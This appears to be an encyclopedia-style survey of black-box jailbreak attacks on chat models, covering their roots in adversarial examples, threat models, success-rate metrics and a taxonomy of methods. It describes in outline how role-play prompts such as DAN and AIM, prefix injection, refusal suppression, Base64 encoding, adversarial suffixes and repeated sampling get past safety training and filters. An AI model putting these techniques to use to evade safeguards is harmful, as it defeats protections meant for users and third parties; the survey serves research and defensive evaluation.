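# Black-box jailbreak prompting of chat language models as an adversarial attack

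## What a jailbreak prompt is and how it came to be studied as an attack

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a safety-trained chat model produce content that its developer's policy disallows. The attacker submits it through the same chat window or programming interface as any other customer. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have mostly studied such prompts as adversarial attacks. Research on adversarial attacks began with spam filters and image classifiers, and much of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

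### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text collected from the internet. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes the usual later stages in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a small, high-quality set of ideal assistant responses. People then compare alternative responses, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the chat model generates text, and training makes it more likely to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

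These stages are not specific to refusals, which the model learns from the examples. If the ideal response to a request is a polite refusal, or if people prefer the refusal in a comparison, training makes the model more likely to refuse that request and similar ones. What the model should refuse is based on the provider's content policy, a prose document that lists forbidden uses. These policies are broad. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite the rule that a model should not produce outputs that can "harm others", and someone at the developer has to turn such a rule into many specific examples.

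The model therefore only tends to refuse what the policy forbids. Its weights make a refusal more or less probable given the exact text so far, and it has no list of banned topics to check before each reply. The service usually samples its reply from those probabilities, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Training examples cover a small part of the ways to phrase a request, and a refusal may be improbable for a phrasing far from all of them. The model also retains at least some of the material that the developer wanted to suppress. NIST describes attackers who target the later training stages to recover capabilities that those stages had curbed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) makes a similar point about conflicting instructions within one input, which the model resolves by "learned heuristics rather than hard constraints". That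 description seems to fit refusal just as well.

Many providers add guard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs. These are usually learned too, and an outsider often cannot tell which component blocked a request. "Target model" therefore means the chat model plus any filters its provider runs around it.

### An example, and where the term stops

Suppose a provider's policy forbids lemonade recipes. The plain question "How do I make lemonade?" is the base request, and the model refuses it. The attacker then rewrites the request while keeping its goal, for example by placing it in a piece of fiction, translating it into another language, or splitting it across several messages. If the reply contains a recipe that works, the rewritten input was a jailbreak prompt. If the reply is a story about a lemonade stand with no recipe in it, the attack failed, even though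 the model did not refuse. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides which outcome occurred.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often call it that. Willison (2024), a programmer who helped popularise the term prompt injection, titled a blog post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" because he kept seeing the two confused. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions that somebody else gave the model. In the standard case, an assistant reads a user's email, and a stranger sends the user a message with instructions buried in it. When the assistant retrieves the message, the model may act on those instructions because it receives instructions and data in one stream.

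*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection partly by who attacks. A jailbreaker is typically the user, who controls the input directly, whereas an indirect injection sits in outside data. This doesn't separate jailbreaking from direct injection, in which the user overrides the application's own instructions. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, offer a cleaner test. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, which is content that safety training taught the model to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding a trusted instruction. Under these definitions, an attack can be both or only one of the two. A user who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has injected but not jailbroken it, because safety training didn't teach the model to refuse that request. Getting disallowed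 content from a model that has no application instructions is only a jailbreak, since there is no trusted instruction to override.

The literature has not settled on this usage. NIST classifies jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks". *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one intrusion. The injection delivers the attacker's text to the model, and the jailbreak removes the restriction that would have kept the model from acting on it. In research on black-box jailbreak prompts, the attacker is normally the user, who has to get past the model's safety training and the provider's filters.

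A jailbreak prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a model is behind a provider's interface, the input is usually all that an attacker can reach. Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model on new examples, or prune parts of the network, until it stops refusing. Rando and colleagues count both methods among current attacks, and note that this would have seemed odd in earlier adversarial research, where an attacker allowed to retrain an image classifier could simply train it to be inaccurate.

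### Adversarial examples in classifiers

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Spammers learned early to misspell telltale words and to pad their messages with innocent ones, and NIST dates the research demonstrations against simple (linear) spam filters to 2004. The term adversarial example comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

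minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in its valid range.

The symbol ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimiser that follows the network's gradients, which measure how the output shifts as each pixel changes. For every network and every image they studied, they found an altered image that the network misclassified but a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

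Random noise is far less effective against a classifier than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left the classifier right 51% of the time, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains the idea with a picture of a panda that a network recognises until someone perturbs it slightly.

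The field also had a clear test for success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual form, in which an altered input x′ succeeds if the classifier gets it wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how different x′ is from the original input x and ε is some small number. Without the distance limit, an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog and count the label "dog" as an error. A computer can check both conditions instantly, but neither carries over intact to chat models. Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that a disallowed reply is a failure whatever prompt produced it, so nothing obvious limits how far the attacker may stray from the base request.

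### Attacking a classifier from outside

The optimisation above needs white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights and internal computations. A company that sells image recognition over the internet gives its customers only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read the outputs. Researchers found that they could attack such a model without its gradients, either by preparing the attack on a different model or by querying the target repeatedly.

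A surrogate model is one that the attacker can inspect and uses to prepare inputs for another model that the attacker cannot inspect. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial examples made for one network sometimes fooled another. Between pairs of their digit classifiers, the error rate on these examples ranged from 2% to 87%.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) built a complete transfer attack. They began with a small set of inputs (for digits, ten images of each numeral) and asked the target model to label each one. They trained a surrogate model on these labels, used it to find which changes to an input altered its output, made new inputs by applying those changes, and asked the target to label them too. After a few rounds, the surrogate imitated the target's boundaries between classes closely enough to be useful.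 They then computed adversarial examples on the surrogate by white-box methods and sent them to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, a deep-learning service, mislabelled 84.24% of them. With simpler surrogates, the rates against models hosted by Amazon and Google were 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers had set up all the target models under their own accounts, but the companies' systems trained the models and kept their internals hidden.

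Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, queried the target directly and tested attacks for three kinds of output. When the target returned a probability for every label, they estimated the missing gradient by sending many copies of the image, each with a little random noise, and seeing which copies raised the probability of the wanted label. They then changed the image in that direction. When the target returned only the top label and its score, they started from a picture of the wanted class and gradually blended in the original image while keeping the wanted label on top. When it returned only the top label, they measured how well the wanted label survived random noise and used that in place of a score. All three versions worked against a standard image classifier, but they needed very different numbers of queries.

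| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

The ratios are rough, since each row uses a different algorithm and the last uses 100 images instead of 1,000. They are also old, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Still, attacks that saw only a label needed far more queries in these experiments than attacks that saw a score. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million queries to one commercial image filter would cost about $2,400.

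Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, while Ilyas and colleagues required a particular one, which is harder. Ilyas and colleagues cite evidence that examples made using surrogate models transfer less reliably when a particular label is required. A jailbreak seems closer to this harder task because the attacker wants an answer to a particular request.

### From shared prompts to published attacks

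OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon began to write prompts against its refusals and pass them around. Many were role-play prompts, which asked the model to act as a character exempt from its rules. The best known went by the name DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Joseph Thacker, a security engineer whom SecurityWeek quoted on an edition of the NIST taxonomy, was still singling it out as a real-world example after the fashion for it had begun to pass into the research literature. The work was trial and error by hand, and its authors rarely recorded how often a prompt succeeded. (Researchers later gathered such prompts into collections.)

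In 2023 several groups began treating jailbreaking as an adversarial attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* highlights that year's finding that an adversarial suffix, a string of text appended to the request, could work across several language models. Andy Zou and colleagues, who reported it, followed almost every step of the method used to attack image models. They computed the suffix with gradients on models whose weights were public, then tried it on commercial models, using the public models as surrogates. They had no mathematical expression for "harmful", so they instead optimised the probability that the reply would open with words of agreement. They scored success by searching the reply for set phrases, a kind of measure that Rando and colleagues call crude. PAIR, another method from 2023, relied on querying the target model, with a second language model that read each reply and rewrote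 the prompt.

The analogy with attacks on images was imperfect. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by one per cent as they can a pixel, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. They also reported that human experts were still finding better jailbreaks than optimisers could, whereas optimisers did better on images. That judgement, first published in February 2025, may not hold for newer automated attacks.

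Providers have since replaced the chat models of 2022 and 2023 and trained newer ones to resist the famous prompts, so the DAN prompt and the success rates from those years don't indicate how a current model will respond.

### What the attacker knows, changes and sees

Carlini and colleagues describe an adversary by its goals, knowledge and capabilities, which together form a threat model. The definition of a jailbreak prompt already gives the adversary's goal in outline. The attacks differ mainly in three ways.

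An attacker with black-box access does not know the model's weights, but may have read the provider's policy and the published papers on its defences, and may own similar models. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box setting.

The attacker can change the text of the prompt, which usually does not have to resemble the base request. Some services also let the customer write the standing instructions or the earlier turns of the conversation, which gives the attacker more text to control.

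Attackers differ in how much of the target's output they see. A service may return token probabilities along with its reply, which many writers on chat models call grey-box access, although Ilyas and colleagues counted it as black-box. More often the service returns only the reply, or a notice that the request was blocked. An attacker who prepares everything on a surrogate model may see nothing from the target until the actual attack. An ordinary chat reply doesn't fit neatly on the scale used for classifiers, because it comes with no score, but an attacker can still learn from the wording of a refusal which part of the prompt to rewrite.

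## The attack stated formally: goal, knowledge, feedback and budget

Papers on jailbreaking mostly write the attack down in the same few symbols. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, treat the target model as a function M that takes a prompt and returns a response. The attacker starts from a base request P, which M would normally refuse, and applies a transformation T to obtain the jailbreak prompt T(P). The target returns M(T(P)). A judge J then reads the response together with the base request, and the attack succeeds if

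J(M(T(P)), P) = 1.

In the lemonade example, P is "How do I make lemonade?" and T might be a translation into another language. J returns 1 if the response is a usable recipe and 0 otherwise.

T stands for whatever the attacker does to the text, by hand or by machine. Many attacks read earlier replies before writing the next prompt, so a single fixed T doesn't describe them well. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by numbering the attempts. At attempt b, the attacker builds a new prompt, possibly using the responses to attempts 1 to b − 1.

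M includes the provider's filters. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a service that sends each prompt to the chat model and a separate defence at the same time. A jailbreak prompt has to get past the defence and also keep enough of the original intent to draw a disallowed reply. Meeting the first requirement probably makes the second harder to meet, since disguising the request more heavily makes the model more likely to miss it too.

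### Why the judge receives the base request

The judge sees P but not T(P). Xu and colleagues explain that the transformation may change the text so much that nobody could tell from the rewritten prompt whether the response matches the attacker's intent. For example, if T(P) asks for a story about a lemonade stand, a story with no recipe in it answers T(P) completely, and the judge can recognize the failure only by comparing the story with P. A judge who read T(P) could also make the opposite mistake and take a harmful reply for harmless, because the attacker wrote T(P) to look harmless.

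Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) report in *AutoJailbreak* that models frequently answer jailbreak prompts with off-topic text. They argue that such replies don't show that safety training worked, even though the attacker got nothing from them. A judge who checks only for refusals would count these replies as successful attacks.

Other papers use a judge that reads only the response. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines success as a response whose offensiveness score exceeds a threshold. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), GPT-4 labels each response safe or unsafe. Such a judge detects disallowed content whether or not it answers the question. It would count a forbidden recipe for iced tea as a success against the lemonade request, and it could miss a reply such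 as "yes, four of them", which is disallowed only as an answer to P. Success rates from the two kinds of judge would therefore measure different events even if neither judge made mistakes.

The definition above also leaves out chance. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes it by defining the attacker's aim as finding the prompt that maximises Pr(J = 1), where the randomness comes from how the target generates text. Cui and colleagues require only that some successful prompt exist. A prompt that works once in 500 tries could satisfy their condition but would score 0.2% under *TASO*'s.

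### Goal, knowledge and capability

The division of a threat model into goal, knowledge and capability comes from earlier work on attacks against spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes it in detail in a review of ten years of that research. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the adversary acts rationally towards the goal within the limits of what they know and can do. Once all three parts are specified, an analyst can write the best attack as an optimisation problem.

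Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's goal by the type of security violation, which can be integrity (evading detection while the system otherwise works normally), availability (stopping the system from serving its users) or privacy (extracting information about the system, its users or its data). A jailbreak resembles an integrity violation, but only loosely, because the attacker is also the user the system serves. NIST's taxonomy has a further category for generative AI, which the OECD's summary calls misuse violations. Vassilev's slide presentation of the taxonomy refers to restrictions that a system's owner places on its use, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm others, and this description fits a content policy quite closely.

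Biggio and Roli also ask how specific the goal is. An attacker may need to fool the system on a particular input or on any input, and to get a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Someone who wants the lemonade recipe needs a specific answer to a specific request. A tester who wants to show that a model's safeguards are weak needs only some disallowed reply to any request, which is much easier to get. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who also wants to spend little effort and to find prompts that work across many requests and models. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, one prompt or procedure that works across many disallowed requests.

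The attacker's knowledge in this scheme has four components: the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all of them. Biggio and Roli's grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but lacks the data and the parameters. They call the black-box case "zero knowledge" but note that the attacker still knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a malware detector, for example, must have some idea of whether it analyzes programs as they run or only examines their code, because inserting code that never executes won't affect a detector that analyzes running programs.

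An attacker facing a chat model similarly has some knowledge, such as the published content policy, but typically doesn't know the weights, the training examples or the filters' design. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* adds the system prompt to this list of unknowns. (The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the service places before the user's text.)

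Capability covers what the attacker can change. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers who can tamper with the training data from those who can alter only the inputs to a finished model. A jailbreaker belongs to the second group. Biggio and Roli also allow for constraints on the alteration. For example, malware altered to evade a detector must still run to be useful to its author. Similarly, a jailbreak prompt must still produce a reply that answers P, and the judge enforces this by reading the output.

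### What the attacker can vary

The attacker's options depend partly on the service. They include:

- the wording of the request, including any story or role placed around it;
- its language or format, such as a translation, a table or a piece of computer code;
- the number of turns, since the attacker can spread a request over a conversation;
- the number of samples, since the attacker can send the same prompt, or slight variants of it, many times;
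- the system prompt, where the service lets customers write their own;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.

Papers make different choices from this list, and reviews of the field classify attacks largely by those choices. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* allows only one message to the target, although the attacker may consult other models while writing it. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) allows conversations of any length and any prompt features the API offers. In work by He and colleagues, attacks can learn from earlier replies, but each prompt is sent to the target without the conversation so far.

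The system prompt can change an attack's success rate even when the attacker does nothing new. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreak prompts against seven open models in their default configuration. They then resent the same prompts after adding system prompts that gave the models a personality, such as extraverted or conscientious. These system prompts had nothing to do with safety, and plain disallowed requests still failed every time. With one attack on Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, the success rate rose from 2% to 58%. With another attack on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

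At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. The conscientious one raised the rate by 56 percentage points with one attack on Llama-2-7B, but by four points with a second attack on that model and not at all with a third. Park and colleagues therefore write the success rate as ASR(m, a, s), a function of the model, the attack and the state that earlier instructions put the model in. All seven models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain. Still, it seems unwise to quote a success rate without saying which system prompt was used.

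Who controls the system prompt depends on how the attacker reaches the model. A developer using the API often writes it, while someone using a company's chat window has to accept the company's version. The same model can therefore be a different target for two attackers. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling, in which the user writes the opening words of the model's reply, because they want to measure failures that come from the model's behaviour.

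### What comes back from each query

The more feedback an attacker gets about how close an attempt came to success, the less they have to guess about what to try next. This feedback ranges from detailed to sparse, and most kinds have a rough counterpart in the work of Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers.

| Feedback | What one query reveals | Nearest setting for image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
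| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each of several tokens | Partial information: scores for the top few labels |
| Full reply | The text, with no score attached | No close counterpart |
| Refused or blocked | One yes-or-no signal | Label only |
| Nothing | No information before the final attempt | Transfer from a surrogate model |

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate partial information with Google's Cloud Vision service, whose scores did not add up to one. Their example of label-only access is a photo application that tags pictures without giving confidence scores. Their query-limited setting instead restricts how many queries the attacker can make. This budget can apply at any level of feedback.

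Token probabilities are valuable because a reply's first words tend to determine the rest. Wang and colleagues show this by splitting the chance of success according to how the reply opens. Let A be a set of openings that make a refusal less likely, such as words of agreement, and let B be a set of openings typical of refusals. Then

Pr(success) = Pr(A) × Pr(success | A) + Pr(B) × Pr(success | B).

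The second product is usually small, because a reply that opens with an apology rarely goes on to answer. An attacker who sees token probabilities can estimate Pr(A) from a single query, even if the reply is a refusal. If a small edit to the prompt raises Pr(A) from 0.1% to 0.3%, this attacker can see the improvement at once. An attacker who sees only replies would most likely get a refusal both before and after the edit, and would need thousands of samples to detect the difference reliably.

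The signal is imperfect because Pr(A) is only one factor in the product. Wang and colleagues describe prompts for which the model agrees at first but then produces irrelevant text or refuses. These prompts raise Pr(A), but Pr(success | A) stays low.

An attacker who sees the full reply can tell whether the model misunderstood the request, answered half of it, or recognised it and declined. How much the attacker learns depends on how varied the replies are. He and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that chooses its next strategy based on the target's last response. With up to 100 target calls per request, it succeeded on about 90% of requests against two Llama models but only 38.5% and 16% against two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models' nearly uniform refusals may have given the attack little information for choosing its next strategy.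 They did not test this explanation separately, and the models differ in many other ways.

When a filter stops the exchange, the attacker may learn only that the exchange was blocked. The attacker in *DoubtProbe* sees the final outcome, including any reply the system releases, but not the classifier's internal scores. This is the least informative feedback that still permits a search, and in 2026 researchers reported that it was enough to defeat guard classifiers that AI companies had deployed.

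### The dispute over "black-box" and "grey-box"

Researchers agree that an attacker who sees the weights has white-box access, and that one who sees only replies has black-box access. They disagree about how to classify an attacker who sees both replies and token probabilities. Services that offer these probabilities usually return their logarithms, called log probabilities or logprobs.

Wang and colleagues' black-box attacker queries the model through its API and receives log probabilities for the top tokens. They report that OpenAI's API returned up to 20. This follows the older usage for classifiers. Biggio and Roli's black-box attacker may receive confidence scores, and NIST says that query access, which black-box attacks rely on, returns "labels or model confidences".

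Others call the same access grey-box. *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines grey-box access as partial visibility of the system through auxiliary signals, such as confidence scores and log probabilities. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the label for an attack that relies on exposed log probabilities.

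Some papers define the black-box setting more strictly and exclude output probabilities. *To Survive, I Must Defect* gives its attacker only the final text. Lu and colleagues exclude both the next-token probabilities and the sampling settings. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes attacks that use output probabilities as having "partial internal access" and warns that these attacks may do worse under strictly black-box conditions.

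Papers have given several of these labels to the attack in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), which uses log probabilities to guide a random search over the prompt. Xu and colleagues list it under black-box access with a surrogate model, while Park and colleagues call it grey-box. Lu and colleagues cite it as an example of an attack that uses knowledge their black-box attacker lacks.

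Part of the confusion seems to come from using one scale for both prior knowledge and feedback. Biggio and Roli grade what the attacker knows beforehand, such as the features and the kind of algorithm. Hong and colleagues, writing later, also grade what each query returns. An attacker who knows that the target is a language model of a familiar design, but sees only its replies, might be grey-box on the first scale and black-box on the second.

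An attack that needs token probabilities cannot work against a service that hides them, even if it is called black-box. For chat models, Hong and colleagues' usage is more informative because it separates attacks that need only the reply from those that need an extra signal. A reader comparing two "black-box" results should check what each query returned.

### Counting successes within a budget

The simplest measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of base requests for which the judge records a success. If the attacker sends one prompt per request and the judge records a success for 30 out of 100 requests, the ASR is 30%. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* uses this measure, which suits an attack that submits each prompt once. ASR becomes ambiguous when an attack allows repeated attempts, because a success on the first attempt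 counts the same as one on the ninetieth.

This problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes the usual solution, a query budget that limits the number of queries per input. An attack that hasn't succeeded within the budget counts as a failure. He et al. apply the same idea to jailbreaks by counting target calls. Each response the target model generates is one call, so a request that asks the service for five alternative replies counts as five.

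Let B be the budget. For each base request, the evaluator lets the attack make up to B calls and stops at the first success. The score sᵢ(B) is 1 if request i succeeded within those calls and 0 otherwise. For n requests,

ASR@B = (s₁(B) + s₂(B) + … + sₙ(B)) / n.

Suppose an attack is tried on five base requests. Three first succeed, one each at calls 1, 2 and 3, and the other two never do. One request in five has succeeded after the first call, so ASR@1 is 20%. ASR@2 is 40% and ASR@3 is 60%. ASR@4 is also 60%, because the fourth call adds no successes. A paper could therefore accurately report either 20% or 60% for the same attack on the same model. He and colleagues ask for the whole curve of ASR against the budget B to avoid this ambiguity, particularly because two attacks can swap rank as the budget grows.

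They also report the average number of target calls used, counting the full budget for each request on which the attack fails. In the toy case with B = 4, this is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.8 calls. With B = 100 it would be 41.2, even though the attack succeeded on the same three requests after the same number of calls. These averages are therefore comparable only when the budgets match.

The protocol of He and colleagues measures an attack's budget in calls to the target rather than in money or computation. They argue that every black-box attack must call the target, whereas only some use an attacker model (a second language model that writes or revises the prompts). Anyone can count target calls, while the computation inside a commercial model is a trade secret. Providers also restrict calls to the target. The protocol reports calls to the attacker model separately, since an attack can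 reduce its target calls by rewriting prompts many times first.

Still, the number of calls to the target doesn't measure all the resources an attack uses. Hong and colleagues include tokens, computation, time and money in an attacker's resource budget, and a call with a very long prompt uses more of these than a call with a short one. Preparation is harder to account for, since a person may spend weeks writing a template that succeeds on the first call, and only that call is counted. According to He and colleagues, some recent systems also carry what they learned from one request over to the next. A count per request then assigns the calls used for that learning to the early requests alone, which understates the effort behind the later ones.

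### Repeated attempts

A budget can matter even when the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If a model refuses 99 times out of 100 (p = 0.01), someone who asks 100 times (K = 100) has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 95% at about 300. The same formula gives the chance that a judge reports at least one false positive, so long runs of attempts need an accurate judge.

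The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the attempts are independent, but either assumption may not hold. At temperature zero the model always chooses its most probable token, so resending an identical prompt should produce essentially the same reply, and 100 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learns from the replies may raise p, in which case the formula underestimates the attack's chance of success.

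The formula can also give the wrong result if p is an average over requests. Suppose one of five base requests succeeds 5% of the time per attempt and the other four never succeed. The average p is 1%, which would give an ASR@100 of 63%. The expected ASR@100 is actually about 20%, because the first request almost certainly succeeds within 100 attempts and the others still fail. A success rate measured on single attempts can't distinguish this case from one where every request succeeds 1% of the time, so estimating ASR at a larger budget requires repeated samples for each request.

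### How providers shape the problem

The provider sets many of the quantities in these definitions. Commercial services impose quotas and rate limits on customers' calls. He et al. add that repeated adversarial queries may lead to warnings, restricted access or a suspended account. This concern predates chat models. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) observes that many queries from one computer might arouse suspicion and lead a cloud service to stop answering.

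By the formula for repeated attempts, at p = 0.01, stopping the attacker after ten attempts instead of 100 cuts the chance of success from 63% to just under 10%. Training the model until p is 0.001, while still allowing 100 attempts, has about the same effect. This comparison somewhat overstates the limit's benefit, because an attacker with several accounts can recover some of the lost attempts. Bans also change which attack is best, since one that draws many refusals before succeeding may look efficient in a laboratory but get the attacker's account banned in practice. Hong and colleagues therefore include stealth, meaning how far the attacker must avoid detection, in their description of the attacker.

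Providers also decide how much feedback to return. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues could not use the search that worked on other models against Anthropic's Claude models, which did not expose log probabilities. They instead transferred prompts from another model or used prefilling, and still reported a 100% success rate on all the Claude models of that time. Providers can also withdraw prefilling, since it is a feature of the programming interface.

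Finally, the provider can change M itself by replacing the model or retraining a filter behind the same interface, without telling customers. *To Survive, I Must Defect* assumes that the attacker is querying "a static remote instance", and most formal statements make the same assumption implicitly by writing M without a date. If M changes during a long search, earlier replies may mislead the attacker about the current model. Cui and colleagues note that earlier methods may achieve high success rates only on specific models or versions, and researchers who repeat an experiment a month later may be testing a different system under the same name.

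## Literature reviews: how the attacks are classified

Researchers have published dozens of ways to turn a base request into a jailbreak prompt, and reviews classify them by different principles. Some group attacks by the model weakness they exploit, others by how the attack works, what the attacker needs to know, or which resources the attack uses. Each principle is useful for some purpose, but the categories don't match across reviews, and the same attack can be "black-box" in one and "white-box" in another.

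### Two hypotheses about why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sorted attacks by cause. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because training rewards a chat model for predicting text, following instructions, and refusing what the policy forbids. These goals agree on most inputs, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase and then answer the request. The phrase is harmless, and training penalises refusals of harmless instructions, so the model tends to write it. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most probable continuation is the answer the attacker wants. In the notation of Wang and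 colleagues, the attacker raises Pr(A), the chance of an opening that makes refusal unlikely, by asking for one. A related attack, refusal suppression, imposes style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model may learn to read Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters and digits, without ever seeing a Base64 request refused. If the lemonade question is written in Base64, the model can understand it, but its training to refuse may not carry over. Wei and colleagues also put ciphers, translation, deliberate misspelling, synonyms and unusual output formats in this category.

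The distinction matters for defence because a developer could add refusals of Base64 requests to the training data, but more examples wouldn't obviously remove a conflict between objectives. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would fix neither problem. The training method behind InstructGPT penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained behaviour, so some trade-off between safety and pretraining remains at any size. Larger models also acquire more skills that safety training has to cover. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

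### What the 2023 tests found

Wei and colleagues tested the hypotheses by using them to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in March and April 2023. They applied 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unaltered, to 32 base requests. The requests came from the two companies' red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before outsiders do. The companies had used such examples to inform their safety training, so these should have been hard cases for an attacker.

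The researchers read the replies themselves and labelled each one a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy. The table gives the share of on-topic answers for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
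| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| AIM, a role-play prompt popular at the time | 75% | 0% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are ablations, which remove the element thought to make the attack work and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The success rates fell, as the hypothesis predicts, but the numbers are small. For prefix injection, the drop from 22% to 6% on 32 requests is a drop from seven successes to two. The comparison is also uninformative about Claude, on which neither version of prefix injection ever worked. The evidence from refusal suppression is slightly stronger because reversing the rules brought the success rate to zero on both models.

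To check that the attacks weren't tuned to those 32 requests, the researchers ran the three best attacks on 317 others. GPT-4 had generated these requests, and both GPT-4 and Claude refused them in plain form. The researchers did not look at this set until data collection was over. The largest combination succeeded on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. At least one of the three attacks succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

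Claude refused AIM every time, and even refused a harmless request placed inside the role-play prompts, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it specifically against them. It was still vulnerable to the other methods. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 because it mostly failed to decode the request, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could decode Base64 and was therefore open to the attack. But AIM worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, so the more capable model was not more vulnerable to every attack.

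Wei and colleagues described this evidence as "indirect confirmation" because they could not inspect the weights or training data of commercial models. An attack built on a hypothesis may succeed for some other reason, and their Base64 results show how hard the causes are to separate. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time and encoding only the reply 6%, but encoding both succeeded 34% of the time. Unfamiliar input alone doesn't seem to explain why the form of the reply matters so much. The researchers suggested that the opening of the reply influences whether the model refuses, which is also how they explained prefix injection.

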